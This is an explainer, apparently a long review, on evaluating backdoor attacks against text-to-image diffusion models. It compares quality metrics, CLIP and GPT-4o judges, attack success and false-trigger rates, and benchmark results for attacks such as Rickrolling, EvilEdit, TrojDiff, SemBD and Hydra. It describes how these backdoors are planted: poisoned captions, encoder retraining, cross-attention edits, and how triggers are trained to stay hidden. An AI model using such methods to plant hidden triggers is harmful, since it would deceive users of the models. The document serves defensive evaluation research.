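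where $x$ and $x'$ are two real pictures, $y$ and $y'$ are two generated ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all such pairs. If the sets are alike, pictures from different sets are as similar on average as pictures from the same set, and the result is 0. This estimate has no systematic error from sample size. Jayasumana and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, combined the same idea with CLIP features and called the result CMMD. They found that FID can contradict human raters and give inconsistent results as the sample size changes.

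An older alternative is to measure quality and variety separately, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. TrojDiff reports that, on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, precision was about the same after the horse attack as after harmless fine-tuning (81.9% against 81.3%), but recall was lower (59.9% against 61.4%). The backdoor may have slightly reduced variety, which can't be seen from the 0.12 rise in FID, although a gap this small could also be chance.

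The backdoor comparisons of 2025 and 2026 rarely use the newer measures. BackdoorDM and the SemBD paper both measure utility with FID, CLIP scores and LPIPS, and neither uses the kernel distance, CMMD or DINOv2 features for this. That may not matter much when comparing a backdoored model with its own clean baseline, since many of FID's errors affect both models similarly. It matters more when differences are small or when comparing results between papers.

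### Why good quality can't rule out a backdoor

Utility tests use clean inputs, which leave the backdoor inactive. Even if a few inputs contained the trigger, an average over all the outputs would hide their effect. For example, if a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten of 10,000 images show the target, five standard deviations from the mean, the FID rises by about 0.0002. The sampling error for 10,000 images is almost as large, about 0.00015 on average.

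The scores of clean and backdoored models also overlap. In the TrojDiff experiments on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, a model with harmless fine-tuning had an FID of 4.60, while a backdoored model that reproduced Mickey Mouse almost perfectly when triggered had an FID of 4.59. In the SemBD comparison, the model backdoored with EvilEdit had a better FID than the clean model and an attack success rate of 100%. A poor score isn't evidence of a backdoor either, since ordinary fine-tuning can worsen the score.

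LPIPS can show that someone changed a model if the user has the original. But people who download a fine-tuned model want its pictures to be different, so a high score wouldn't surprise them. The textual-inversion backdoor in BackdoorDM would also pass this check, because its clean pictures are almost the same as the original model's.

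## How is success judged when the target is an object, a style or a patch?

A target such as a zebra has no reference image, so a judge has to look at each triggered picture and decide whether the attack worked. The criteria for success depend on the attack.

### The main text-triggered attacks

Rickrolling the Artist changes only the text encoder. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder and $E$ the copy that the attacker retrains. For an ordinary prompt $v$, let $v^*$ be the same prompt with the trigger, and let $y$ be the prompt that the attacker wants in its place. In the version that Chen and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion 3, training minimises the average of

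$$-\cos\left(E(v),E_0(v)\right)-\beta\,\cos\left(E(v^*),E_0(y)\right)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the backdoor gets. The part with $v$ keeps ordinary prompts as they were. The part with $y$ makes the encoder treat the triggered prompt as a request for $y$, which may be an unrelated scene or the original prompt with one object, style or action changed.

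BadT2I fine-tunes the denoising network to paste in a preset patch, swap one object for another or apply a style whenever the prompt contains the trigger. An extra loss term keeps the fine-tuned network's behaviour on clean prompts close to the original's.

Personalization attacks misuse methods that teach a model a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. The attacker pairs photographs of one thing with a phrase for another, so that "beautiful car", for example, generates something other than a car. Two such personalization methods are textual inversion, which changes only the trigger's vector, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model itself.

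EvilEdit uses a formula to edit the matrices that turn tokens into keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so that the trigger gets nearly the same keys and values as the target. This requires no photographs or training.

In VillanDiffusion's caption version, the denoising network learns to return one fixed image, so MSE can decide whether the attack succeeded.

BiBadDiff, which Pan and colleagues introduced in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2024), changes only the training data. The attacker adds a patch to some training images and captions them with the wrong class. A prompt for that class may then produce the patch, the wrong object or both, so an evaluator has to decide which counts as success.

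### The available judges

A trained image classifier can detect whether a picture shows the target, but each new target needs a new classifier or a suitable label in an existing one. Most alternatives use models that accept a text description of the target.

The simplest measure is the CLIP score, computed against the target text instead of the prompt. An evaluator can report the average score, count the pictures that score above a cutoff, or check whether each picture is closer to the target text than to the original prompt. The last two methods classify each picture as a success or failure, so they also give an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of pictures that succeed.

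The average CLIP score is hard to interpret alone because failed pictures don't score 0. The table illustrates this with the CLIP score and ASR that Chen and colleagues report for each type of target in their adapter-based attack.

| Target | CLIP score, backdoored model | CLIP score, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | ASR, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 30.36 | 30.61 | 99% | 0% |
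| Action | 22.98 | 23.18 | 77% | 0% |

The clean model has the higher CLIP scores even though it never showed the target, probably because its scores come from pictures of the target prompt itself. If so, they are the best result an attacker could expect. The backdoored model reached 99% of the clean model's score for both targets, but 1% of its pictures failed the success test for one target and 23% for the other.

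For the action targets, the attacker replaces the verb "pointing" with an action in which two things touch. A picture with the right people and objects but the wrong action still matches most of the target text, so this failure hardly lowers the score.

The scale of the score can also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues report a score of 15.03 for clean Stable Diffusion 3 on ordinary captions, while the clean model in the SemBD comparison scored 26.44. Stable Diffusion 3 is unlikely to follow prompts that much worse than the other model, so the two teams probably computed the score differently.

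Another problem is that someone has to choose the cutoff. *Awakening the Hydra* sets it at the 25th percentile of the similarities for clean pictures, so a quarter of those pictures fall below it. A clean model tested on similar pictures should then have an accuracy of about 75%, but the paper reports 94% to 96%. Either the cutoff came from a rather different set of pictures or its description is incomplete.

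Visual question answering is more direct. A model trained to answer questions about images is given a picture and a question, and its answer is recorded. Chen and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to a model called BLIP-VQA when the target was a whole prompt or an action, and used classifiers when it was an object or a style. They also ran these tests on the clean model, which scored 0% for all four types of target, so false alarms were rare.

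A multimodal language model such as GPT-4o can also answer questions about pictures, and it handles a wider range of wording, so one model can judge patches, objects and styles without retraining. People can also judge the images, and automatic judgments are usually checked against theirs, but people are slow and don't always agree with each other.

### How BackdoorDM questions GPT-4o

Lin and colleagues wanted one procedure for all the target types in their benchmark that have no fixed image. It produces three scores:

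1. For the ASR, GPT-4o sees a picture made from a triggered prompt and answers one yes-or-no question about the target. The ASR is the share of pictures for which the answer indicates success.
2. For the preservation success rate (PSR), GPT-4o answers questions about the remaining details of the prompt, which the backdoor should have left alone. The PSR is the share of those details that survive.
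3. For clean accuracy, GPT-4o sees a picture made from a clean prompt and answers questions about all the details. The score is the share that the picture gets right.

For example, the prompt might be "three black dogs running on the beach" and the backdoor might replace dogs with cats. The ASR question might be whether the picture shows a cat. The PSR covers the other four details: there are three animals, they are black, they are running, and they are on a beach. Clean accuracy also covers a fifth detail, that the animals are dogs.

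Suppose the model draws these four pictures from the triggered prompt:

| Picture | Shows a cat | Other details kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three black cats running on the beach | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Two white cats running on the beach | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| One black cat asleep on a sofa | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Three black dogs running on the beach | No | 4 of 4 |

The ASR is 3 out of 4 (75%), and the PSR is 11 out of 16 (69%). Only the first picture does exactly what the attacker wanted, so the rate of complete success is 25%, which neither score shows.

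The last picture raises the PSR even though the backdoor didn't activate. An attack that never works would have an excellent PSR, because an ordinary picture keeps the details of its prompt. If the evaluator counts only the three pictures with cats, the PSR falls to 7 out of 12, or 58%. This figure better measures how precise the backdoor is when it activates.

A low PSR isn't always a fault. When Rickrolling replaces the whole prompt with another, the attacker intends to lose the original details, and in a patch attack the patch may simply cover a detail.

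The wording of the questions also affects the result. "Are the dogs black?" has no good answer when the picture shows black cats, and a strict judge would answer no. "Are the animals black?" avoids this problem. A picture of a cat beside three dogs would pass "Is there a cat?" unless the judge also has to check that the dogs are gone.

Asking about details separately limits how much one mistake by the judge affects the score. If GPT-4o answered each of the five clean-accuracy questions correctly 95% of the time, a perfect picture would score 95% on average. If the evaluator instead required all five answers to be right and the mistakes were independent, only $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of perfect pictures would pass.

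### How far CLIP, GPT-4o and people agree

*PEPPER* checks two automatic judges, CLIP and GPT-4o, against people. Three annotators decided whether each of 200 pictures contained the attacker's target, and their majority verdict served as the truth. CLIP matched that verdict on 99.0% of the pictures (two mistakes) and GPT-4o on 98.5% (three mistakes).

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because all 200 pictures came from models running behind the PEPPER defence, which rewrites prompts to stop the backdoor from activating. Across the nine attack settings in that part of the paper, ASR with the defence averaged about 12% when measured by CLIP and 10% when measured by GPT-4o. If the sample was spread evenly over the settings, only 20 to 25 pictures showed a target, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators on nearly nine pictures out of ten.

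About 95% of the remaining successes came from VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed image. The other three attacks, Rickrolling, textual inversion and EvilEdit, would have contributed about one successful picture in total. The check is good evidence that the two judges rarely report a target that isn't there, but it can't show how often they detect a successful object replacement.

CLIP made two mistakes and GPT-4o made three, so their verdicts can differ on at most five of the 200 pictures, or 2.5%. On other pictures in the same paper, the gap between the two judges was much larger. The short prompts have the form "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones use captions from MS-COCO.

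| Attack and trigger | Prompts | Defence | ASR, CLIP | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V]" | Short | None | 100% | 100% |
| Textual inversion, "[V]" | Long | None | 21% | 42% |
| Textual inversion, "[V]" | Short | T2IShield | 93% | 38% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | Short | None | 100% | 100% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | Short | T2IShield | 51% | 15% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | Long | None | 50% | 41% |

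CLIP and GPT-4o agree when an undefended attack works almost every time on a simple prompt. With textual inversion on long prompts, they must have disagreed on at least 21% of the pictures, assuming both judged the same ones. Their results differ most after T2IShield, which tries to disable the trigger and often damages the rest of the picture. CLIP may be detecting traces of the target that GPT-4o doesn't count as an object, but no people judged these pictures, so it's unclear which model's results are more accurate.

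With UFID, a detector that discards suspicious inputs, the reported ASR for EvilEdit with the trigger "beautiful cat" and a short prompt is 99% when CLIP is the judge and 11% when GPT-4o is. The judges alone can't explain this gap. Both accepted every picture from the same attack without a defence, so they should also agree about whatever UFID let through. Perhaps the two figures come from separate runs with different detection settings. The paper's statement that UFID leaves the ASR above 80% for every attack except VillanDiffusion on short prompts is true only of the CLIP figures.

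### Human ratings in the Hydra study

*Awakening the Hydra* compares CLIP with people on undefended models, and many of its attacks succeed. Eight simulated attackers, all using the same method, add backdoors to one model in turn. The comparison includes BAGM, an attack that can target the text encoder or the denoising network, and Nightshade, which poisons training images. These are the results on MS-COCO with 500 backdoored concepts:

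| Attack | ASR, people | ASR, CLIP | Clean accuracy, people | Clean accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| Hydra | 98.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Rickrolling | 62.3% | 63.3% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| BAGM | 73.3% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 34.2% |
| Nightshade | 71.7% | 66.7% | 58.0% | 34.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0% | 1.2% | 53.3% | 32.5% |

(The table leaves out EvilEdit because the paper gives identical figures for it on all three datasets, without explanation.)

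The two ASRs differ by at most five points, which is within the margin of error for 100 human ratings. People never found VillanDiffusion's target in this setting and CLIP almost never did, so CLIP's false-alarm rate was probably low.

On clean accuracy, however, people accepted 77.2% of BAGM's ordinary pictures and CLIP accepted 34.2%. CLIP therefore accepted at most 44% of the pictures that people accepted ($34.2/77.2 \approx 0.44$). For Hydra, the same kind of calculation puts the share between 86% and 96%.

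Hydra's clean accuracy is about 14 points higher than BAGM's when judged by people and 53 points higher when scored by CLIP, so CLIP makes Hydra's advantage look much larger. No single correction for CLIP's errors could fix this comparison, because its hit rate depends on the attack. The cutoff is a likely reason for this dependence. If an attack makes every picture slightly less similar to its prompt, many acceptable pictures can fall below the cutoff at once.

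Human and CLIP scores can also rank versions of an attack differently. Hydra combines a search for good triggers with a special training procedure. With only the trigger search, its ASR on another dataset was 85.0% when judged by people and 91.7% when judged by CLIP. With only the training procedure, the figures were 92.5% and 81.7%. The training procedure therefore appears to contribute more to the ASR than the trigger search when people judge the pictures, but less when CLIP is used. The gap between the human scores could be due to chance if each is based on about 100 pictures.

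Human and CLIP judgments of attack success may agree on one dataset but not on another. For BAGM on ImageNet with 250 concepts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 59.4% when judged by people and 79.2% when measured with CLIP, by far the largest gap in the study. But 59.4% is also the human score for BAGM on LAION with 250 concepts, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. The Hydra study used only one annotator per picture, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. *PEPPER* used three annotators in its check but doesn't report how often they all agreed.

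### One name for several measurements

Both 2026 studies define the ASR as the share of triggered pictures that show the target, but they use different tests for whether a picture shows it. For a replaced object, Chen and colleagues count a picture as a success if a classifier trained for that target accepts it. *Awakening the Hydra* counts a picture as a success if its CLIP similarity is above a cutoff. It also averages the success rates within each of the eight attackers and then across attackers, so the result differs slightly from a plain average if some attackers have more concepts than others.

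Some definitions of success combine several conditions. A 2025 study of backdoors in ControlNet, an add-on that lets a sketch or a pose guide the picture, counts an output as a success only if it is judged unsafe and has a similarity above 0.7. The resulting ASR cannot exceed the rate for either condition alone. If 90% of the outputs were unsafe and 80% were similar enough, the ASR would be between 70% and 80%, depending on how many outputs failed both tests. A team that checked only for unsafe content could report 90% for the same pictures.

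The stricter definition, which requires both an unsafe-content verdict and similarity to the target, measures the attacker's control. The verdict alone is closer to a measure of harm, because an unsafe picture is still harmful to whoever sees it, even if it looks nothing like the target the attacker wanted.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of judge. *PEPPER* reports that EvilEdit, with the trigger "beautiful cat", had an ASR of 100% on short prompts but 2% (judged by CLIP) or 5% (judged by GPT-4o) on long ones. The paper attributes this to the attention weights over all the tokens adding up to 1, so that a longer prompt leaves less attention for the trigger.

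But another possible explanation is that a clean model might often ignore the trigger words "beautiful cat" in long prompts. In the paper's examples, these words follow an unrelated caption, such as one about a person lying on a bed, and the model might draw only the person on the bed. The backdoor would then have no cat to turn into a zebra. If a clean model drew a cat for only 5% of these prompts, an ASR of 5% would mean that the backdoor worked almost every time it could.

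Counting the cats that a clean model draws from the same prompts would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. The test could instead use captions in which the cat is already part of the scene, which would also be closer to how people write prompts.

### Repeating a test when the judge is a closed model

*PEPPER* doesn't give a version date for GPT-4o. OpenAI has released several versions under that name, so the name alone doesn't fully identify the judge. GPT-4o also runs only on servers that OpenAI and its partners control, whereas anyone can download CLIP or BLIP-VQA and run the same weights years later.

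OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said at the time that its API, the interface that programs use, would not change for now. Evaluation scripts call the API, so the removal didn't by itself stop anyone from repeating BackdoorDM's tests. OpenAI can also withdraw individual versions from the API, so an evaluator has to check that the version used in the original experiment is still available.

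In principle, a model other than GPT-4o can answer the benchmark's questions, but its scores may not be comparable with GPT-4o's. A newer model might count the dogs more accurately, for example, which would change the PSR and clean accuracy even if the pictures stayed the same. Lin and colleagues specified GPT-4o in the abstract of the February 2025 version of their paper, but in the final version they describe the judge as a multimodal large language model and don't name one in the abstract.

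If evaluators publish the generated pictures along with the exact questions, the answers and the judge's version, someone with a different judge can rescore the same pictures. If the ASR then moves from 60% to 70%, the change comes from the judge. Publishing only the backdoored weights is less helpful, because generating new pictures adds random variation.

The overlap should include pictures from every attack, and people should label some of them. With 100 successful and 100 failed pictures per attack, an evaluator could estimate a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate to within about six percentage points when the true rates are 90% and 10%. A random sample often won't contain enough successes and failures. The 200 pictures in the PEPPER check probably had fewer than 25 successes, and choosing pictures from undefended and clean models would have supplied enough of each.

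## Does the backdoor fire only on its trigger?

The attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often triggered inputs produce the attacker's target. A model that generated the target for every input would score 100%, even though its backdoor would be easy to notice. To check whether a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, an evaluator has to count how often the target appears for inputs that lack the trigger.

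### Two meanings of "specificity"

In the BadDiffusion paper, "specificity" means how closely triggered outputs match the target. Lin and colleagues use the word similarly in BackdoorDM, where "model specificity" covers the scores computed on triggered inputs. In medicine, by contrast, the specificity of a test is the share of healthy people who test negative. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be the share of untriggered inputs that don't produce the target.

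The two meanings can give opposite verdicts. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered inputs through a model that always outputs the target:

| | Target appears | Target doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 1,000 | 0 |
| Trigger absent | 1,000 | 0 |

The model gets a perfect score on BackdoorDM's specificity, which uses only the top row, but 0% on specificity in the medical sense, which uses only the bottom row.

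The preservation success rate (PSR) is the share of a prompt's other details that survive in a triggered picture. It doesn't measure whether the backdoor fires only on its trigger. A model that turned every dog into a cat, with or without the trigger, could have a PSR of 100% if it kept the rest of each scene. PSR would be near 0 for a backdoor that replaced the whole scene, even if it fired only on the exact trigger.

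### The false trigger rate

In their paper on the SemBD attack, Chen, Jiang and colleagues measure "trigger specificity" in the medical sense. Their false trigger rate (FTR) is the probability that a prompt with an incomplete trigger activates the backdoor. For test prompts $u_1,\dots,u_M$ that each lack part of the trigger,

$$\mathrm{FTR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the picture for } u_j \text{ shows the target}\right]$$

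This is the formula for the ASR, applied to inputs that should leave the backdoor inactive.

SemBD's trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. In one version, any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard makes the model generate an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Paraphrases are supposed to activate this backdoor, and the ASR was 100% on 100 new ones written by GPT-5. To measure the FTR, Chen, Jiang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the scene, with 100 prompts of each type. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

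| Change to the trigger | Example prompt | FTR, SD 1.5 | FTR, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
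| Three parts missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | "The people at the beach are enjoying watching the kite" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor stays inactive on most prompts that are unlike the trigger but often activates on similar ones. On SDXL, removing the butterfly from the prompt stopped the backdoor completely, while removing the cat left it active more than a third of the time, so the butterfly seems to matter more to this trigger.

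The paper also gives overall rates of 3.04% for SD 1.5 and 5.72% for SDXL, much lower than the averages of about 7% and 14% over the six incomplete types in the table. This is probably because the overall rates come from different prompts, built from trigger fragments that the attack had trained the model to ignore. If so, the table is the better guide to how the model treats new prompts.

Without that training against fragments, the overall FTR was 77.78% on SD 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. The ASR was 100% on both models with or without the training, so ASR alone cannot distinguish a backdoor that activates on about four in five fragments from one that rarely does.

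### Inputs close to the trigger

A full evaluation needs several kinds of near-trigger input, because a backdoor can pass one test and fail another.

If a backdoor makes "beautiful dog" produce a cat, an ordinary prompt for a dog should still produce a dog. BackdoorDM comes close to testing this. It gave five backdoored models untriggered prompts that name a dog, and a classifier recognised a dog in only 48.5% to 54.0% of the pictures. It lists no clean model for comparison, but the textual-inversion backdoor, which leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged, scored 51.7%, so a clean model would probably score about the same. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of false activation. Counting cats in the same pictures would be a more direct test.

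The BadT2I attack with the trigger "I love diffusion" initially produced its target patch even when prompts contained only some of these words, according to *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. After a change to the training loss, the patch appeared only when the full phrase was at the start of the prompt.

A partial trigger can also have a partial effect. *Personalization as a Shortcut* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned to draw a particular can for the made-up word "[V]". When a prompt combined "[V]" with "car", the model drew a car with a texture like the can's. A judge that only checked whether the picture showed a can would miss this. The two-word trigger "[V] dog" worked better, since the partial match "[V] can" did not produce the target can.

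*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) lists both a Cyrillic "o" and a Greek one, which look the same but have different character codes. If the Cyrillic letter is the trigger, prompts with the Greek one should produce ordinary pictures.

Paraphrases of a trigger and words related to it may also activate a backdoor. For the trigger "beautiful dog", these would include "pretty dog" and "beautiful puppy". *TokenScanner* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters, reports that most fragments of a trigger can activate the backdoor, as can most of the tokens it found close to the trigger in the text encoder's vector space. This suggests that training often attaches the target to a small region of related tokens, not just the exact trigger.

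In *Awakening the Hydra*, each trigger is meant to affect only one object and do nothing when paired with another. During training, the attackers also add triggers to ordinary prompts and leave the matching pictures unchanged, so the model learns to ignore triggers in other contexts. The paper shows example pictures in which the wrong trigger has no effect, but doesn't report how often this happens.

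### Triggers that people type by accident

A backdoor can pass all these tests and still surprise honest users, because some of them will type the exact trigger. This matters as much to the user as a false activation would, and it can expose the attacker.

The risk that someone triggers a backdoor by accident depends more on the trigger than on the attack. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes triggers that English speakers rarely type, such as a zero-width space and a Cyrillic "o", in its test set, but also ordinary phrases such as "beautiful cat", "cool car" and "I like this photo." *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "tq dog", which hardly anyone would write by chance, as the trigger for EvilEdit, and common words such as "coffee" and "github" for VillanDiffusion.

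Even an unusual character can appear in ordinary prompts and set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it. One of the Rickrolling triggers in that paper is "á", and its target is a whale leaping out of the water, so a prompt for a street in Málaga could produce the whale instead.

The expected number of accidental activations is the number of prompts, times the share that contain the trigger, times the ASR. If one prompt in 20,000 contained the trigger "beautiful dog", a million prompts would produce about 50 accidental activations at an ASR of 100%. Evaluators could estimate the share from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

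### Weak noise triggers

Inputs that resemble BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger are most likely in image repair, where some users will supply photos of people wearing real glasses. A test of that backdoor should include such photos and fainter versions of the trigger.

TrojDiff's attack works less well when the blended trigger pattern is fainter. When Chen, Song and Li raised $\gamma$, the weight of the noise against the Hello Kitty picture, from 0.6 to 0.9, the ASR for horses fell to 83.4% with DDPM, and from 87.3% to 79.1% with DDIM. They attribute the drop to greater overlap between triggered and clean noise, which makes the two harder for the network to distinguish during training. The attack also weakened when they shrank their other trigger, a white square, to the smallest size.

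Clean and triggered noise overlap heavily at a single pixel but very little across a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In clean noise, the average of their squares is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the average is at most 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.021. A simple rule that labeled an image "triggered" when its average was below 0.9 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 images. The trigger is therefore detectable even at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the network probably failed to learn to use all the available information.

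This experiment measures missed activations, not false ones. Chen, Song and Li also appear to have trained a new network for each $\gamma$, so the results don't show how a backdoor responds when its trigger is weakened after training. To test that, an evaluator could keep the network trained at $\gamma = 0.6$, gradually weaken the trigger and record the share of generated images that are horses at each strength.

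Without the trigger, about 10% of the pictures should be horses, as in the training data. If the network responded to 5% of clean noise as if it contained the trigger, the share would rise to $0.95 \times 10\% + 5\% = 14.5\%$. Chen, Song and Li could easily have detected such a rise, because they generated 50,000 pictures from clean noise and already had a classifier that recognises horses, but they used these pictures only to measure quality and variety.

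### How many inputs are enough?

Finding no false activations doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives approximately

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 prompts activates the backdoor, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false activations in a million prompts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

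SemBD's 0% on unrelated prompts comes from 100 prompts, so by this rule the true rate could be as high as 3%. SemBD may have used several pictures per prompt, since a rate of 17.8% is impossible with exactly 100 pictures. Extra pictures would lower the 3% limit less than extra prompts would, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

The result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Results from three thousand prompts about kites and aeroplanes are weak evidence of how the model will respond to a prompt that mentions a butterfly. Because judges make mistakes, evaluators should also run the same prompts through a clean model. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would report about six activations in 300 prompts even if the model had no backdoor.

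### What published evaluations report

Among the attacks discussed here, SemBD has the most detailed published test of false activation. The VillanDiffusion paper also gives rates for captions without the trigger, but it doesn't sort the captions by how close they are to the trigger.

BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and BackdoorDM rely mainly on average clean quality, such as FID on clean inputs. An average can hide a backdoor that activates on one narrow group of prompts. Suppose 3% of the test captions mention a dog and the model draws a cat for every one. Clean accuracy would fall by at most three percentage points, and FID would probably change little.

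A large drop in clean accuracy is easier to notice but still ambiguous. When the Hydra attack used random triggers instead of carefully chosen ones, its human-judged clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 45.3%. The model may have been generating the attackers' targets for ordinary prompts, or only bad pictures. Counting how many of the failed pictures showed a target would have distinguished the two.

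## What did BackdoorDM find when it tested the attacks under shared settings?

BackdoorDM puts nine attacks and four defences into one code base, which removes some of the differences that make the original papers' scores impossible to rank. Lin and colleagues posted the first version, with two visualization tools, in February 2025 and presented the final version, with three, at NeurIPS that year.

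### The set-up

The nine attacks include three with noise triggers (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion) and five that work through the prompt (Rickrolling, BadT2I, Personalization, EvilEdit and BiBadDiff). BadT2I appears in three versions, which target a patch, an object and a style. Rickrolling and Personalization each appear in two versions.

Lin and colleagues describe the attacks with one training objective that has three terms. An attack can have up to three aims: show the target when the trigger is present, keep the rest of the triggered picture as the prompt describes it, and leave clean outputs unchanged. The second aim doesn't apply when the target is a fixed image, because the target fills the whole picture.

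The noise-triggered attacks run on a small CIFAR-10 generator, and MSE measures how closely 10,000 triggered outputs match the target. The text-triggered attacks run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and most also run on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their attack success rate (ASR), preservation success rate (PSR) and accuracy on clean prompts come from GPT-4o's answers to questions about the pictures. Every ASR from GPT-4o is a multiple of 0.1%, which is consistent with 1,000 pictures per attack. If so, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way.

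### Fixed images

The table compares the results in the first version of the benchmark with those in the attacks' original papers. The original MSEs for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion are ranges over several triggers and targets at a 10% poison rate. TrojDiff's are for the Mickey Mouse target with the DDPM sampler.

| Attack | MSE, original paper | MSE, BackdoorDM | FID of the clean generator, original paper | FID after the attack, BackdoorDM |
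|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.0026–0.0095 | 0.0200 | 14.83 | 18.21 |
| TrojDiff | 0.000010–0.000015 | 0.0700 | 3.18 | 19.71 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0004–0.04 | 0.0300 | 11.15–16.39 | 13.50 |

BadDiffusion has the lowest MSE in the benchmark and VillanDiffusion has the lowest FID, so the top-ranked attack depends on the metric. TrojDiff ranks last on both, although its original paper reported more accurate copies than the other two attacks at these settings.

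The gap between BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion probably has little to do with how the attacks work. With the stochastic setting Lin and colleagues chose for VillanDiffusion, the two attacks have the same loss function. If both also ran under the DDPM sampler, BackdoorDM tested nearly the same attack twice, yet the MSEs were 0.02 and 0.03 and the FIDs were almost five points apart. The cause could be the length of training, another setting or chance. Until someone repeats the runs, differences of this size between other noise-triggered attacks are weak evidence that one method is better.

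BadDiffusion also did worse in BackdoorDM than in its original paper. Chou and colleagues reported FIDs of 7.42 to 10.98 at a 10% poison rate, while BackdoorDM reported 18.21, although both teams trained for 50 epochs. BackdoorDM's MSE of 0.02 was at least twice as high as any of the ten MSEs that Chou and colleagues reported at that poison rate.

### What could explain the gap for TrojDiff?

TrojDiff's FID rose from about 4.6 in the original paper to 19.71 in the benchmark, and its MSE rose by a factor of several thousand. Several differences in set-up could contribute:

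- **Starting weights.** If BackdoorDM started from weights like those in the BadDiffusion experiments, and not from TrojDiff's much better generator, an FID near 4.6 was never likely.
- **Number of pictures.** If the benchmark used fewer than TrojDiff's 50,000, that would raise the FID, but probably by only a couple of points.
- **Training length.** Lin and colleagues gave TrojDiff 500 epochs. With batches of 128 images, that is about 195,000 steps, nearly twice the original 100,000, so too little training is an unlikely cause.
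- **Sampling code.** A small mistake in rewriting TrojDiff's special sampler could leave some of the trigger in every picture.
- **Pixel scale and target.** A different pixel scale would explain only a small part of the rise in MSE. A different target image could make the attack harder, but the original paper's targets give no reason to expect a change this large.

A change in how the benchmark computes FID can't be the main reason, because it would affect all three attacks. If it had added 15 points to every score, VillanDiffusion's true FID would be negative, which is impossible.

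The MSE is harder to explain than the FID, because weaker starting weights should make ordinary pictures worse but shouldn't stop a network from memorising one image in 500 epochs. The MSE also stays at 0.07 across poison rates and samplers, which suggests a problem in the sampling or scoring code.

To narrow this down, an evaluator could train a network with the original TrojDiff code, then sample from it and score the results with BackdoorDM's code. An MSE near 0.07 would mean the problem is in the benchmark's sampling or scoring, while one near 0.00001 would mean it is in the benchmark's training. Until someone runs this test, TrojDiff's last place applies only to BackdoorDM's implementation and shouldn't count against the attack itself.

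### Replaced objects

BackdoorDM has five entries for object replacement on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of numbers are the benchmark's results, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two are estimates based on them.

| Attack | ASR | PSR | Clean accuracy | Details kept when the target appears | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.80% | 5.50% | 83.41% | 3% | 3% |
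| Personalization, textual inversion | 88.70% | 30.34% | 84.27% | 23% | 21% |
| EvilEdit | 61.10% | 85.25% | 83.01% | 87% | 53% |
| Personalization, DreamBooth | 51.30% | 60.22% | 70.87% | 50% | 26% |
| BadT2I | 40.30% | 82.19% | 83.94% | 80% | 32% |

Rickrolling almost always produces its target (ASR) but keeps almost nothing else from the prompt (PSR). EvilEdit produces its target less often but keeps most of the other details. Among the attacks other than EvilEdit, a higher ASR always comes with a lower PSR. EvilEdit scores higher than BadT2I and DreamBooth on both measures.

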